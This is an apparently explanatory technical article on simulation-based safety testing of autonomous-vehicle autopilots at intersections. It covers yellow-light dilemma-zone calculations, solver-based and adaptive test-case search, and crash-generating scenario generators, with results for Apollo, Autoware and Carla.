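1. The tester supplies the old test case, the traffic rules written as a logic program, and the routes of the new vehicles.
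2. A simulator steers each new vehicle and the two example ego vehicles along the middle of their lanes. This produces paths that real steering can follow, but their timing is still open.
3. An answer set solver, a program that finds every set of facts consistent with given rules, lists the possible orders of events such as entering a lane, leaving it or stopping. It keeps the orders in which one ego vehicle cuts off a new vehicle and the other gives way to everyone.
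4. For each order, an SMT solver, which looks for numbers that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities, searches for times and speeds within the cars' acceleration limits.
5. If it finds them and the resulting drives do not collide, the program outputs the new test case. Otherwise it tries the next order.

For example, one rule requires a driver to yield to a vehicle that has already entered the intersection from another road. Suppose a new car enters at 3 seconds and leaves the ego vehicle's lane at 5 seconds. The ego vehicle breaks the rule if it enters at 3.5 seconds and reaches the new car's lane at 4.5 seconds, but obeys it if it waits until 5.5 seconds. The answer set solver needs only the order of these events, and the SMT solver supplies the times.

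Separating the order from the timing makes the search manageable, because there are finitely many orders and the solver can check them all. Karimi and Duggirala found no such test cases when they used random sampling instead.

### Results at three intersections

Karimi and Duggirala tested one of Carla's built-in autopilots, alone and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel that restricts what the autopilot may do. In every test case, the ego vehicle had to turn left.

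| Test case | Carla autopilot | With RSS |
|---|---|---|
| Four-way stop, one other vehicle | pass | pass |
| Four-way stop, two other vehicles | fail | pass |
| Four-way stop, three other vehicles | fail | fail |
| T-intersection, several oncoming vehicles | fail | pass |
| Y-intersection without signs, two other vehicles | fail | software error |

At the four-way stop, the first vehicle crosses from the left. The second comes from the opposite side and drives straight on, so the vehicle under test cannot turn as soon as the first has passed. The third also comes from the left, in the other lane. The autopilot failed as soon as the oncoming vehicle appeared, and RSS delayed the failure by one step.

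Every test case has a solvability certificate, so none of the failures resulted from an impossible test. Five test cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the four-way stop shows which additional vehicle the autopilot could not handle. A single hard test would not show this.

### What the two methods guarantee

For a given car and starting speed, Li and colleagues' conditions give a distance beyond which going first is safe, and waiting is safe at any distance. Karimi and Duggirala's method guarantees that each test case is solvable and harder than the one before, but it does not measure how much harder the case is or how close it is to being unsolvable. It also cannot rank two test cases if each has a solution that the other lacks.

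Their guarantee of solvability is also weaker than it sounds, because the solver chooses the ego vehicle's example drive and the new vehicles' movements together. The example drive can therefore depend on what the other vehicles will do later, which a real autopilot doesn't know when it has to decide. At the yield sign, though, stopping before the zone is safe whatever the arriving vehicle does.

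With either method, passing one test does not imply that an autopilot would pass the easier ones. Driving that passes a test with three vehicles would also pass with two, but the autopilot may drive differently when it detects one fewer vehicle. The inference holds only if the autopilot is rational, and Apollo was not rational at the yield sign. It waited correctly when the arriving vehicle was 80 m away, but broke a rule when the vehicle was 160 m away, even though it could then have either waited or gone first.

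If the ego vehicle crosses ahead of all arriving vehicles, Li and colleagues' condition can be applied to each of them separately, but it does not cover crossing between two of them. Karimi and Duggirala set no limit on the number of vehicles, and their method also handles intersections where priority depends on who arrives first. In their July 2025 paper, Li and colleagues restrict their tests to roads where signs and markings make priority clear. However, the solver-based method leaves the choice of new vehicles and their routes to the tester, so a series of harder cases may explore only one kind of conflict. The dissertation *Simulation-Based Testing of the Traffic Rules Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* addresses this by combining increasing complexity with a coverage measure that makes the tests more diverse.

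The two methods also make different assumptions about other drivers. In Li and colleagues' formulas, the arriving vehicle may do anything within the speed limit, but in their simulations it has an autopilot and often brakes for the ego vehicle. Karimi and Duggirala's vehicles follow scripted movements whatever the ego vehicle does. A small mistake by the ego vehicle can therefore end in a collision that a human driver in the other vehicle would have prevented by braking.

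Neither study repeats its tests with a different kind of driver on the other road, although a different driver could change the verdicts. Carla's autopilot passed one test from a standstill at 40 m. If a scripted vehicle had held 80 km/h in that test, the scripted vehicle would have entered the zone more than a second before the ego vehicle could have left it, and the test would have ended in a rule violation or a crash.

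## Crossing an intersection when the light turns yellow

When the light turns yellow, the ego vehicle has to either stop before the intersection or get through before the cross traffic starts. A badly timed light can make both impossible. Because cross traffic has to wait for green, the ego vehicle mainly has to judge time, whereas at a yield sign it has to judge the distance and speed of the arriving vehicle.

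### The dilemma zone

Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960), in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a car is driving at speed v and is a distance x from the stop line when the light turns yellow. The driver takes a time δ to react and can brake at no more than a. The car can stop before the line if

x ≥ v·δ + v²/(2a)

To get through without accelerating, the car has to cover the distance x, the width w of the intersection and its own length L before the yellow ends. If the yellow lasts for a time τ, this requires

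x ≤ v·τ − (w + L)

If the greatest distance from which a car can get through the intersection is shorter than the distance it needs to stop, a car between those two distances can do neither. This stretch of road is called the dilemma zone.

In their example, a car travels at 45 mph (20.1 m/s), and its driver reacts in 1 second and brakes at half the acceleration of gravity (4.88 m/s²), so it needs about 61.5 m to stop. The intersection and the car together are 24.4 m long. With 3 seconds of yellow, the car gets through only if it is within 36 m of the line when the light changes. Between 36 and 61.5 m, it is in the dilemma zone, where it can neither stop in time nor get through. The zone disappears if the yellow lasts at least 4.3 seconds. At a much lower speed, the yellow would again have to last longer, because a slow car takes a long time to clear the intersection.

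Gazis and colleagues also timed yellow lights around Detroit. At 13 of the 15 approaches for which they calculated a minimum duration, the yellow was too short even for a driver who reacted in 0.75 seconds and braked very hard. Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) showed that setting the yellow by the 1960 formula for a car at the speed limit can eliminate the dilemma.

The 1960 calculation requires the car to leave the intersection before its light turns red. An all-red phase, during which every direction has a red light, relaxes this requirement. With 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of all-red, the car has to enter within 3 seconds and leave within 5. In the example, this shrinks the dilemma zone from about 25 m to about 1 m.

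### The conditions for a yellow light

Li and colleagues used these durations in their 2024 tests, again with a critical zone of 24 m. The light turns yellow as soon as the run begins. With t_y for the yellow, t_ar for the all-red phase and the same braking and acceleration functions as before, the conditions are:

- To stop before the zone: B(v_e) ≤ x_e
- To enter before red: AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ t_y
- To leave before cross traffic gets green: AT(v_e, x_e + cd) ≤ t_y + t_ar
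- To be able to stop behind the front vehicle: B(AV(v_e, x_e + cd)) ≤ x_f

Caution requires only the first condition, and progress requires the other three.

As in the other layouts, the ego vehicle starts at its stopping distance, x_e = B(v_e). A dilemma zone contains only cars that are too close to stop, so no test case starts inside one. The timing conditions also show whether one exists. If a car at its stopping distance can enter and leave the intersection in time, so can any closer car at the same speed, as long as the road beyond the intersection is clear.

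The table applies the conditions to Apollo. The times follow from Apollo's published acceleration tables, except at 20 m/s, where they are upper limits for a car that holds its speed.

| Initial speed | Distance to the zone | Time to enter (limit 3 s) | Time to leave (limit 5 s) | Critical x_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | 0 m | 0 s | 5.4 s | none |
| 5 m/s | 6.1 m | 1.1 s | 3.8 s | 20.2 m |
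| 10 m/s | 17.3 m | 1.6 s | 3.3 s | 32.2 m |
| 15 m/s | 31.7 m | 2.0 s | 3.2 s | 49.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 50.0 m | 2.5 s | 3.7 s | 59.5 m |

From a standstill, Apollo cannot clear the zone in time, so waiting is the only correct decision. At 15 m/s, it can stop, or it can enter with a second to spare and leave almost 2 seconds before cross traffic gets a green light. Stopping and crossing are also both possible at the other speeds if the front vehicle is far enough away.

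The calculation doesn't include any time for Apollo to react to the yellow. At 80 km/h, Apollo needs 59.5 m to stop and covers 66.7 m during the yellow, so it could take about a third of a second to react without creating a dilemma zone. If it took 1 second, like the driver in the 1960 example, it would need 81.7 m to stop, and the dilemma zone would be 15 m long.

An autopilot can avoid being caught in a dilemma zone by slowing down while the light is still green. Li and colleagues' description of caution at a traffic light includes approaching at a speed from which the car can stop if the light turns red. A car caught in a dilemma zone may therefore have made its mistake earlier, and a test that started with the car already in the zone would not reveal that mistake.

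### What the autopilots did

For each initial speed, Li and colleagues varied only the distance of the front vehicle, from 0 to 320 m beyond the zone. The oracle also checked that the ego vehicle did not enter the zone on red and was not in the zone when a side light was green.

The table gives the number of each verdict for three of the autopilots. A run can break both rules. "Needless waiting" means the ego vehicle waited when conditions allowed it to go.

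| Autopilot | Runs | Entered on red | Left too late | Stopped in the zone | Needless waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 61 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| Autoware | 60 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

A yellow light hardly constrains LGSVL's autopilot, the fourth one, because its simulated car is unrealistically fast and could clear the zone from a standstill in about 1.8 seconds.

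Apollo made the wrong choice at the two lowest speeds. From a standstill, it drove off in all nine runs, although even at full acceleration it would have been about 4 m short of the exit when the side light turned green. At 5 m/s, it could have crossed with more than a second to spare, but it waited in all ten runs, including those with the front vehicle 320 m away.

At higher speeds, Apollo failed only when the front vehicle was close to the exit. At 10 m/s, it waited when the front vehicle was at 0 or 10 m, left the zone too late at 15 or 20 m, and crossed safely at 25 m or more. As in the merge, these failures occurred between the distances where it waited and where it crossed safely. At 15 m/s, it never waited, and it left too late when the front vehicle was at 0 or 20 m.

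At 20 m/s, Apollo entered on red whenever the front vehicle was 30 m away or less. To reach the zone within 3 seconds, it had to average at least 16.7 m/s over the 50 m, but it slowed for the front vehicle without changing its decision to cross. Li and colleagues attribute Apollo's violations to its failure to account for the timing of the lights. Entering on red has also led to investigations of cars in use.

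Autoware waited correctly when starting from a standstill. At 5 m/s, it always went, and it finished crossing too late when the front vehicle was 45 m away or less. There was enough room to cross when that vehicle was at least 11.7 m away, and at full acceleration Autoware would have cleared the zone in about 4.3 seconds. Its decision to go was therefore acceptable in most of these runs, but it accelerated too gently. At 10 m/s and above, it failed only when the front vehicle was within 10 m of the exit.

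Carla's autopilot broke no rules. When it started from a standstill or at 5 m/s, it crossed unless the front vehicle stood right at the exit. This is reasonable because the simulated car needs only about 3.3 seconds to clear the zone from a standstill. At 10, 15 and 20 m/s, it waited in every run.

Under the model, the ego vehicle could have avoided all the rule violations by stopping before the zone. The yield-sign tests support this for Apollo at 10 and 15 m/s. In those tests, Apollo stayed out of the zone from the same distances when the arriving vehicle was 120 m away or less.

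The violations are weaker evidence of danger than a collision. The tests contain no cross traffic, and a car that leaves half a second late may be gone before waiting cars start to move. A car that approached the side light at speed and reached it just as it turned green would be a greater danger. The lack of cross traffic probably also explains why none of the three autopilots stopped in the zone. At the yield sign, they had stopped there for the arriving vehicle.

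### Is waiting at a yellow light a fault?

Li and colleagues describe Carla's autopilot as very cautious because it could have crossed at the higher speeds. This criticism is less convincing here than at a yield sign. In many countries, drivers must stop at a yellow light if they can do so safely, and every test case starts the ego vehicle with just enough room to stop. Under such a law, waiting could be required in all of them.

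Stopping from there takes hard braking, so whether it is safe is debatable. Apollo's maximum braking of 6 m/s² is about what Gazis and colleagues considered the absolute limit under ideal conditions. A driver with another car close behind might have good reason to continue.

The conditions also assume that the length of each phase is known. A camera can detect that a light is yellow, but not how long it will stay yellow or whether an all-red phase follows. If Apollo relied only on the 3 seconds of yellow, it would have to wait at every speed in the table, because it always needs at least 3.2 seconds to clear the zone. Waiting is therefore reasonable for an autopilot without information about the signal's timing. This does not justify Apollo's driving off from a standstill, where waiting would not have reduced safety.

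### Distances that the tests leave out

The tests use only one distance to the intersection for each speed. This leaves out the cases in which the distance alone decides what the car must do. At 15 m/s with a clear road beyond the zone, Apollo must go if it is closer than 31.7 m, must stop if it is more than about 52 m away, and can do either in between.

All the runs at this speed start at 31.7 m, so they provide no direct evidence that Apollo would stop from 60 m, or that it would keep going from 20 m instead of braking and stopping in the zone. A sweep over x_e would test both, and the same formulas give the limits. The sweep would need extra care with the front vehicle, because a car that is too close to stop has no safe response if its exit is blocked.

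### Turning left across oncoming traffic

The four conditions don't include an oncoming vehicle, which is a serious gap for left turns in countries that drive on the right. Without a green arrow, a driver turning left on green has to give way to oncoming traffic that also has green. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) classifies 21 driving behaviours and gives this manoeuvre the highest safety load.

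The car has to judge the gap in oncoming traffic, watch for pedestrians and cyclists on the crosswalks, track the signal, and determine who has priority when oncoming cars are also turning left.

The yield-sign condition can be adapted by treating the oncoming car as the arriving vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting in the middle of the intersection, as drivers often do, and has another 12 m to go. If the curve is ignored, Apollo needs about 4 seconds to drive this distance, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 55 m in that time.

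If no such gap appears, Apollo has to set off within 1 second of the light turning yellow to leave the intersection before cross traffic gets green, but oncoming cars may still enter for another 2 seconds. If it waits until their light is red, it leaves 2 seconds after cross traffic gets green. Li and colleagues' rule against stopping in the zone would avoid this by keeping the car behind the line, but in dense traffic the car might then never get to turn.

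The method Liu and colleagues used for cut-in tests could also produce test cases for this turn. A tester would describe the turn with a few parameters, such as the oncoming car's speed and distance, and estimate from recorded traffic how often different values occur. The tester would then select cases from several levels of risk. Liu and colleagues applied the method to 14 types of urban situation, and Autoware failed at least six.

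Their test checks only for collisions, which would be a weakness here. An autopilot could pass by waiting until the road was empty, or by stopping halfway through the turn while oncoming cars steered around it. At the yield sign, Autoware often stopped inside the zone without a collision, and this kind of test would have passed those runs.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a generated left-turn scenario that researchers recreated with a real car on a closed road. As the car turned, a scooter accelerated into its path. In 60% of 15 runs, the car did not change its path to avoid the scooter, even though the researchers had limited the speed for safety. They call the results definitive evidence that their generated scenarios identify physical risks. But 15 runs of one situation are compatible with a true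 failure rate anywhere from about 32% to 84%. The rate also doesn't show whether the car could have avoided the scooter, because no response is safe if the scooter speeds up late enough.

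## Searching for the boundary when there are many parameters

A grid with ten values for each of two parameters has 100 points. With six parameters, it has a million. At 30 seconds per simulation, one computer would need almost a year to run them all, and every further parameter multiplies the total by ten.

Three surrounding vehicles already require six parameters for their positions and speeds alone, and even a simpler scenario can produce a large grid of test cases. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) describes a rear-end conflict by four parameters taken from reconstructed crashes in China: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, and the deceleration of the car in front. With steps of 0.5 m/s for the speeds, 1 m for the gap and 0.2 m/s² for the deceleration, the grid has 60,480 test cases.

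Interval refinement worked for the merge because the sweep varied only two distances, but it takes too many runs when there are six parameters. A point in a six-parameter grid has 728 neighbours, counting diagonals, and the number of cells along the boundary also grows with the number of parameters. If the boundary cuts across the six-parameter grid as a smooth surface, roughly 100,000 cells lie along it. Tracing it at that resolution would take about one run per cell, even if no runs were wasted elsewhere.

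Testers therefore use the results so far to choose the next test. Most of these methods use a surrogate model, a formula that is quick to compute and predicts the result of a simulation without running it. The methods in this section fix every parameter before the run starts, unlike generators such as *ScenePilot* (2026), which control the surrounding vehicles during the run.

### Sampling where the outcome changes fastest

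An influential early method comes from naval testing. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation that includes a journal article written with colleagues, looks for places where a small change in the test case causes a large change in the outcome. The search works as follows:

1. Run a first batch of randomly chosen test cases.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results.
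3. Draw many new candidates at random and rate each one with the model.
4. Run the candidates with the highest ratings, then return to step 2.

One version of the rating multiplies the steepness of the predicted outcome by the uncertainty of the prediction. The other is faster and uses only a candidate's nearest neighbours among the tests already run. It multiplies the variation in their results by their average distance from the candidate. If the results are verdicts, the variation is the share of neighbour pairs with different verdicts.

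Suppose a candidate has four neighbours at an average distance of 0.1, two that passed and two that failed. Four of the six pairs of neighbours have different results, so the candidate's rating is 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.067. A second candidate has three neighbours that passed and one that failed, at an average distance of 0.2. Three of the six pairs have different results, so its rating is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The search runs the second candidate first because the area around it has been tested less.

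After the runs, a clustering program sorts the results into types of outcome, such as "completed the mission but hit an obstacle". A second program splits each type into connected regions of the parameter space. The method then pairs each test with its nearest neighbour of a different type and keeps the closest pairs, which give an engineer similar tests with different outcomes.

Mullins first tried the search on mathematical functions with known boundaries. With two parameters and five types of outcome, the neighbour-based version needed 500 samples to converge, compared with 1,100 for an even spread. With three parameters, it needed 12,100 instead of 26,200. The search saved a little over half the samples in both cases, but adding the third parameter multiplied the number needed by about 24 for either method.

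Parameters that have no effect also make the search less efficient. When Mullins added as many as ten of them to the three-parameter function, the precision of the basic search fell by about 90%. A version that estimates each parameter's influence and shrinks the range of the unimportant ones lost only about 15%.

The main test system was a simulated underwater vehicle. It had to survey three areas, send data from a fourth within a time window, and return without hitting obstacles or entering a forbidden zone. Mullins varied 18 parameters and submitted a million runs for each method. Testing every combination of just three values per parameter would have required 387 million runs.

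The gains were correspondingly small. The adaptive search found more of the rare outcomes, but its boundary pairs were only 4 to 8% closer together than those from evenly spread samples. The vehicle's software was also deliberately poor at making decisions, so that all types of outcome would occur often. With a good autopilot, the first batch might contain no failures, leaving the search no change in outcome to follow.

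### Predicting untested cases with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a surrogate model that predicts a value for every untested case and also gives the uncertainty of that prediction. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, give the formulas for the predicted mean μ and variance σ² at a new test case x:

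μ(x) = kᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

Here y lists the results so far, K contains the covariances between the tested cases, and k contains the covariances between x and each tested case. The covariance between two cases falls as the distance between them grows. The length scale sets how quickly it falls, and therefore how smooth the results are assumed to be.

To find a boundary, the tester needs a rule that favours uncertain points near the pass mark. Bryan, Nichol and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, developed rules of this kind and applied them to measurements in cosmology. A common one, the straddle rule, gives each candidate the priority

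1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − t|

where t is the pass mark. The priority is positive if the pass mark lies within the 95% range of the prediction, and the candidate with the highest priority is the next test.

A cut-in with two parameters illustrates the rule. The gap can be 10, 20, 30 or 40 m and the speed difference 5, 10, 15 or 20 m/s, which gives 16 possible tests. Each test's result is the gap left when the speeds match, and the pass mark is 0. The tester switches off collisions in the simulator so that the vehicles can overlap, and an overlap counts as a negative gap.

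Suppose the autopilot brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds, as in the UN cut-in condition. The true result is then the gap minus v²/12 minus 0.35v, where v is the speed difference, but the search isn't given this formula. The model starts with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 20 m, and length scales of 20 m for the gap and 10 m/s for the speed difference.

The tester begins with two runs. At a gap of 30 m and a speed difference of 5 m/s, 26.2 m of the gap is left. At 10 m and 15 m/s, the result is −14.0 m, a crash. After these runs, the most uncertain candidate is 40 m and 20 m/s. It is equally far from both runs, and the formula gives each a weight of 0.21. The predicted result is therefore 0.21 × 26.2 − 0.21 × 14.0, or about 2.5 m, with a standard deviation of 18.8 m. The priority is 1.96 × 18.8 − 2.5 = 34.2, the highest of all the candidates.

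After each run, the tester updates the model and applies the rule again:

| Step | Chosen test | Predicted result | Standard deviation | Priority | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m, 20 m/s | 2.5 m | 18.8 m | 34.2 | −0.3 m |
| 2 | 10 m, 5 m/s | 5.9 m | 13.2 m | 20.0 | 6.2 m |
| 3 | 30 m, 15 m/s | 3.6 m | 7.3 m | 10.7 | 6.0 m |

After these five runs, the model predicts the right verdict for all 11 untested cases, and the standard deviation never exceeds about 8 m. The first case chosen was the only one whose verdict the initial model predicted wrongly. But this is an easy example, because the results change smoothly and the length scales suit them. In practice, the search has to estimate the length scales from the same few runs.

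### Shrinking the area the ego vehicle can still drive into

These searches look for the boundary between scenarios the autopilot passes and scenarios it fails. Some of the failures may be unavoidable, as many of the short-gap crashes in the cut-in example would be. Althoff and Lutz (2018), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles*, instead search for the limit of what any driver could do, without running an autopilot.

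They measure difficulty by the drivable area, which at each moment consists of all the places the ego vehicle can occupy without having collided or being bound to collide later. The vehicle has fewer safe responses as this area shrinks, and none when it is empty. The tester sets a small target area, 1 m² in their examples, and the program changes the vehicles' starting positions and speeds until the drivable area is close to the target.

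No formula links the starting states to the area, so the program builds a local approximation. It changes one starting value slightly, recomputes the area at every time step, and records the slope. Once it has a slope for every value, it assumes that the effects add up in straight lines:

new areas ≈ old areas + B·Δx

where B contains the slopes and Δx the changes to the starting values. The program then finds the changes that minimise the squared difference from the target. Because the predicted areas are linear in Δx, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with fast solvers. The speeds have to stay between zero and a chosen maximum, and no predicted area may be negative.

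The straight-line assumption can make the quadratic program overshoot. Suppose the area at some moment is 60 m² and shrinks by 5 m² for each extra 1 m/s of ego speed. To reach 1 m², the program raises the speed by 11.8 m/s. If the true area is then empty, the slopes are undefined and the program cannot continue. A binary search keeps halving the increase, to 5.9 m/s and then about 3 m/s, until some area is left. It starts with the value that affects the area most and tries the others if that fails. The quadratic program then resumes from the repaired case.

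Althoff and Lutz applied the method to three situations:

- On a straight road blocked by an obstacle, the program raised the ego vehicle's speed from 20 to 44.8 m/s, at which a collision is almost unavoidable. This took 0.36 seconds of computing.
- On a two-lane street in Munich with a parked car ahead, it raised the ego vehicle's speed from 14 to 17.9 m/s and moved the cars in the next lane closer together. One gap remained. This took 5.6 seconds.
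- On a rural road with one lane closed for about 60 m, it raised the ego vehicle's speed from 18 to 27.5 m/s and placed an oncoming truck inside the closed section. The ego vehicle has to brake hard for the truck and then get through just before a second car arrives. This took 35 seconds.

The third case requires two correct decisions in a row, and a tester would be unlikely to produce it by varying one distance. But the method isn't guaranteed to find the hardest possible case. A follow-up by Klischat and Althoff, *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, replaces the local approximation with an evolutionary search.

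A remaining drivable area is good evidence, but not proof, that a failure was avoidable. The calculation treats forward and sideways motion separately, but a real car must share its tyre grip between braking and steering. If each surrounding vehicle has a single fixed path, the safe route may also depend on knowing in advance where those vehicles will go, as the example drives of Karimi and Duggirala do. The program can avoid this by removing from the drivable area every place the other vehicles might reach, but this rules out more responses.

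The two kinds of search complement each other. A test case is most informative if the autopilot fails it while the drivable area is still large.

### Newer searches: fewer runs and more kinds of failure

Awasthi and colleagues used a Gaussian process to search for a motion planner's worst cases, rather than the boundary, on a straight two-lane highway with slower traffic ahead. At each step, their program draws a random surface that fits the results so far and tests the scenario at its highest point. It found failures, including runs in which the car left the road, with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid.

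This is a much larger saving than Mullins achieved, but the task was easier. The search could stop once it had found a failure in each group, and a full grid had already revealed those groups. A tester without that grid would not know when to stop. Finding one failure per group also doesn't show how far the group extends.

Zhou's search comes closer to measuring coverage. It tests Apollo in the rear-end conflict, changes some of the parameters at each step, and sometimes accepts a less dangerous case to avoid getting stuck. It found 84% of the safety-critical cases and 97% of those that ended in a crash. Calculating these percentages requires a complete list of the critical cases, which a tester can compile for a set of 60,480 cases but not for a scenario with 18 parameters.

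Zhou doesn't separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. In the hardest corner of the grid, the ego vehicle drives at 16.5 m/s, 13.5 m behind a car that brakes from 5.5 m/s at about 1.85 m/s². That car stops within 8.2 m, so the ego vehicle has 21.7 m to stop. In the merge tests, Apollo needed 31.7 m to stop from 15 m/s. It could avoid this crash only by steering into another lane.

A search that finds many failures may be finding the same one repeatedly. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran 20,635 tests on Apollo's planning software, combining the manoeuvres in its code with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. The search altered these behaviours and kept the variants that came closest to a failure. It found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which the researchers sorted into 156 distinct cases and traced to 15 root causes. On average, each root cause accounted for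 about 35 of the 520 cases.

Kim and colleagues fixed four of the causes, and the failures disappeared. This is stronger evidence of separate defects than a count of crashes. Their tests also covered 63% of the decision outcomes in the planning code. Measuring this requires the source code, which an outside tester of a commercial autopilot would not have.

*Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a genetic algorithm that searches for varied critical scenarios. It keeps a population of test cases, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats this over many generations. Ordinary genetic algorithms tend to converge on one type of crash. To prevent this, this one groups similar cases and carries the most critical case from each group into the next generation.

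Which cases count as "similar" depends on whether the comparison uses their parameters or their geometry at the closest moment. The parameters are the times at which the two cars enter and the other car's speed. The geometry is the angle between the cars' directions and the side of the ego vehicle the other car is on. Two cases with very different entry times can produce the same side impact, which makes them similar in geometry but different in parameters.

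In one typical run at an intersection, the parameter version returned six cases that fell into only two geometric groups. The geometric version returned four cases, all different, including rear-end collisions that the parameter version had missed. Its results were also more diverse on average over ten runs. The researchers repeated the comparison at a roundabout.

The search requires about 30,000 evaluations (a population of 500 over 60 generations), so it saves no runs over a grid with 31 values for each of the three parameters. The ego vehicle also follows a fixed path at 5 m/s and never reacts, so the search finds cases in which a car that ignores the traffic would crash, but does not test an autopilot. A tester would still have to check that each case has a safe response and then run the autopilot on it.

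### When the outcome is not smooth

A surrogate model can predict an untested case only if similar cases have similar results. This assumption fails when Apollo merges from a standstill, where tests at 90 m produced crashes but tests at 85 m and 95 m were safe.

Suppose a Gaussian process with the settings from the cut-in example had only the two safe results, each with a margin of 5 m. At 90 m it would predict a margin of about 5 m with a standard deviation of 0.9 m. The straddle priority would be negative, so the search would test elsewhere, and the model would predict with high confidence that the crash site is safe. A shorter length scale would increase the standard deviation, but the search would then need many more runs.

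The way testers score a run can also create a jump. Javanmardi and colleagues score a near miss by its distance, which puts it just below zero, and a collision by half its impact speed, so a collision at 8 m/s scores 4. The jump doesn't harm a genetic algorithm that only compares cases, but a Gaussian process would smooth over it and misplace the boundary.

Some tests report only a pass or a fail, with no margin. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) adapts the boundary search to yes-or-no results, such as whether a person noticed a faint signal. The search then doesn't need a smooth margin, but the model still assumes that the probability of a pass changes smoothly.

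### When there is more than one boundary

A search that concentrates on a known boundary can miss another one. Under Mullins's neighbour-based rating, a candidate whose neighbours all passed is rated zero, however far away they are, because no pairs disagree. The search is then unlikely to enter a region where the first batch found only passes, even if that region contains a pocket of crashes as isolated as Apollo's island of progress in the merge tests.

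A Gaussian process is better in this respect because its uncertainty grows with distance from the tested cases. A search guided by that uncertainty will eventually sample large gaps between tested cases, but it can still miss an isolated region much narrower than the process's length scale.

Another remedy is to reserve some runs for random tests. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on the failures of a stand-in autopilot and correct the network as results from the real autopilot come in. They draw most tests from the region where the network predicts failure, but a fixed share from the distribution of ordinary traffic. They point out that this guarantees full coverage of the failures with probability one.

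The guarantee holds only as the number of tests grows without limit. Suppose 10% of the tests are random and a pocket of failures accounts for one in 100,000 ordinary situations. If the network wrongly predicts that this pocket is safe, a test hits it once in a million runs on average. The random tests prevent a permanent blind spot, but they find such a pocket ten times more slowly than fully random testing would.

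### When the same test gives different results

All these methods are simplest if a test case always produces the same scenario, which Javanmardi and colleagues assume explicitly. That assumption is false in Zhou's tests, because the braking of the car in front varies randomly within each run.

Mullins studied two kinds of randomness on a mathematical function. In the first, pass/fail results vary only near the boundary, which turns it into a band. The search still concentrated its samples there until the band covered most of the space. In the second, any test can give the wrong result. This is more harmful because a single false failure among passes looks like a new boundary, so the search runs more tests around it. Performance fell steeply as the error rate rose to 10%, although the search still did better than spreading the tests evenly.

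He then added random currents and navigation errors to the underwater simulation and ran each of 40,000 test cases ten times. In one case, the vehicle returned safely about half the time and hit an obstacle the other half, because a small position error changed when it decided to turn back. This change of decision was hardly visible in the mission verdict, but it could be seen in the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area, which varied sharply at that point. Testers should therefore record continuous measurements as well as verdicts.

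Adding a noise term to K lets a Gaussian process account for randomness. The uncertainty at a tested point then no longer falls to zero, so the search may choose the same case again. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski, 2018) compares models and selection rules for this situation.

Repeating each test case uses up many of the runs that the search has saved. If an autopilot fails a test case one time in five, as InterFuser did in one of its merges, a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 14 runs per case, a budget of 10,000 runs covers about 700 test cases.

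## Steering the surrounding traffic towards a crash: ScenePilot and related generators

Many generators control the surrounding vehicles throughout the run instead of fixing a few starting values. In a 20-second run with steps of 0.1 seconds, a scripted vehicle that can accelerate and steer needs 400 values. A grid search can't cover that many, so most of these generators use evolutionary search or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program controls the vehicle, receives a reward after each step and changes its behaviour to earn more. The program is usually rewarded for getting close to the ego vehicle or hitting it.

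A program rewarded for steering the surrounding traffic towards a crash finds crashes quickly, but it can earn the same reward for ramming the ego vehicle from behind as for exposing a mistake by the autopilot.

### Who caused the crashes

In their July 2025 paper, Li and colleagues collected counts of crashes in test campaigns that were not the ego vehicle's fault:

| Test method | Crashes | Not the ego vehicle's fault |
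|---|---|---|
| Random starts, scripted vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (78.6%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| Scripted vehicles trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9% to 36.7% |
| Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 25 (24.0%) |

AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm to change the manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles, while DriveFuzz gives them predefined trajectories. The AV-Fuzzer count comes from a manual analysis in the 2024 paper on DiaVio, a tool that uses language models to diagnose crashes. The DriveFuzz count comes from the TM-fuzzer paper, the 1,109 crashes from the DoppelTest paper, and the reinforcement learning figures from the AuthSim paper. The TM-fuzzer, DoppelTest and AuthSim papers each propose their own generator, so the researchers had a reason to look for flaws in other methods. Li and colleagues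 produced the Leaderboard count themselves.

The 100% figure is unsurprising, because a vehicle that always holds its speed cannot brake for a slower car ahead. The wide spread among the other methods suggests that the share depends heavily on how a generator moves its vehicles.

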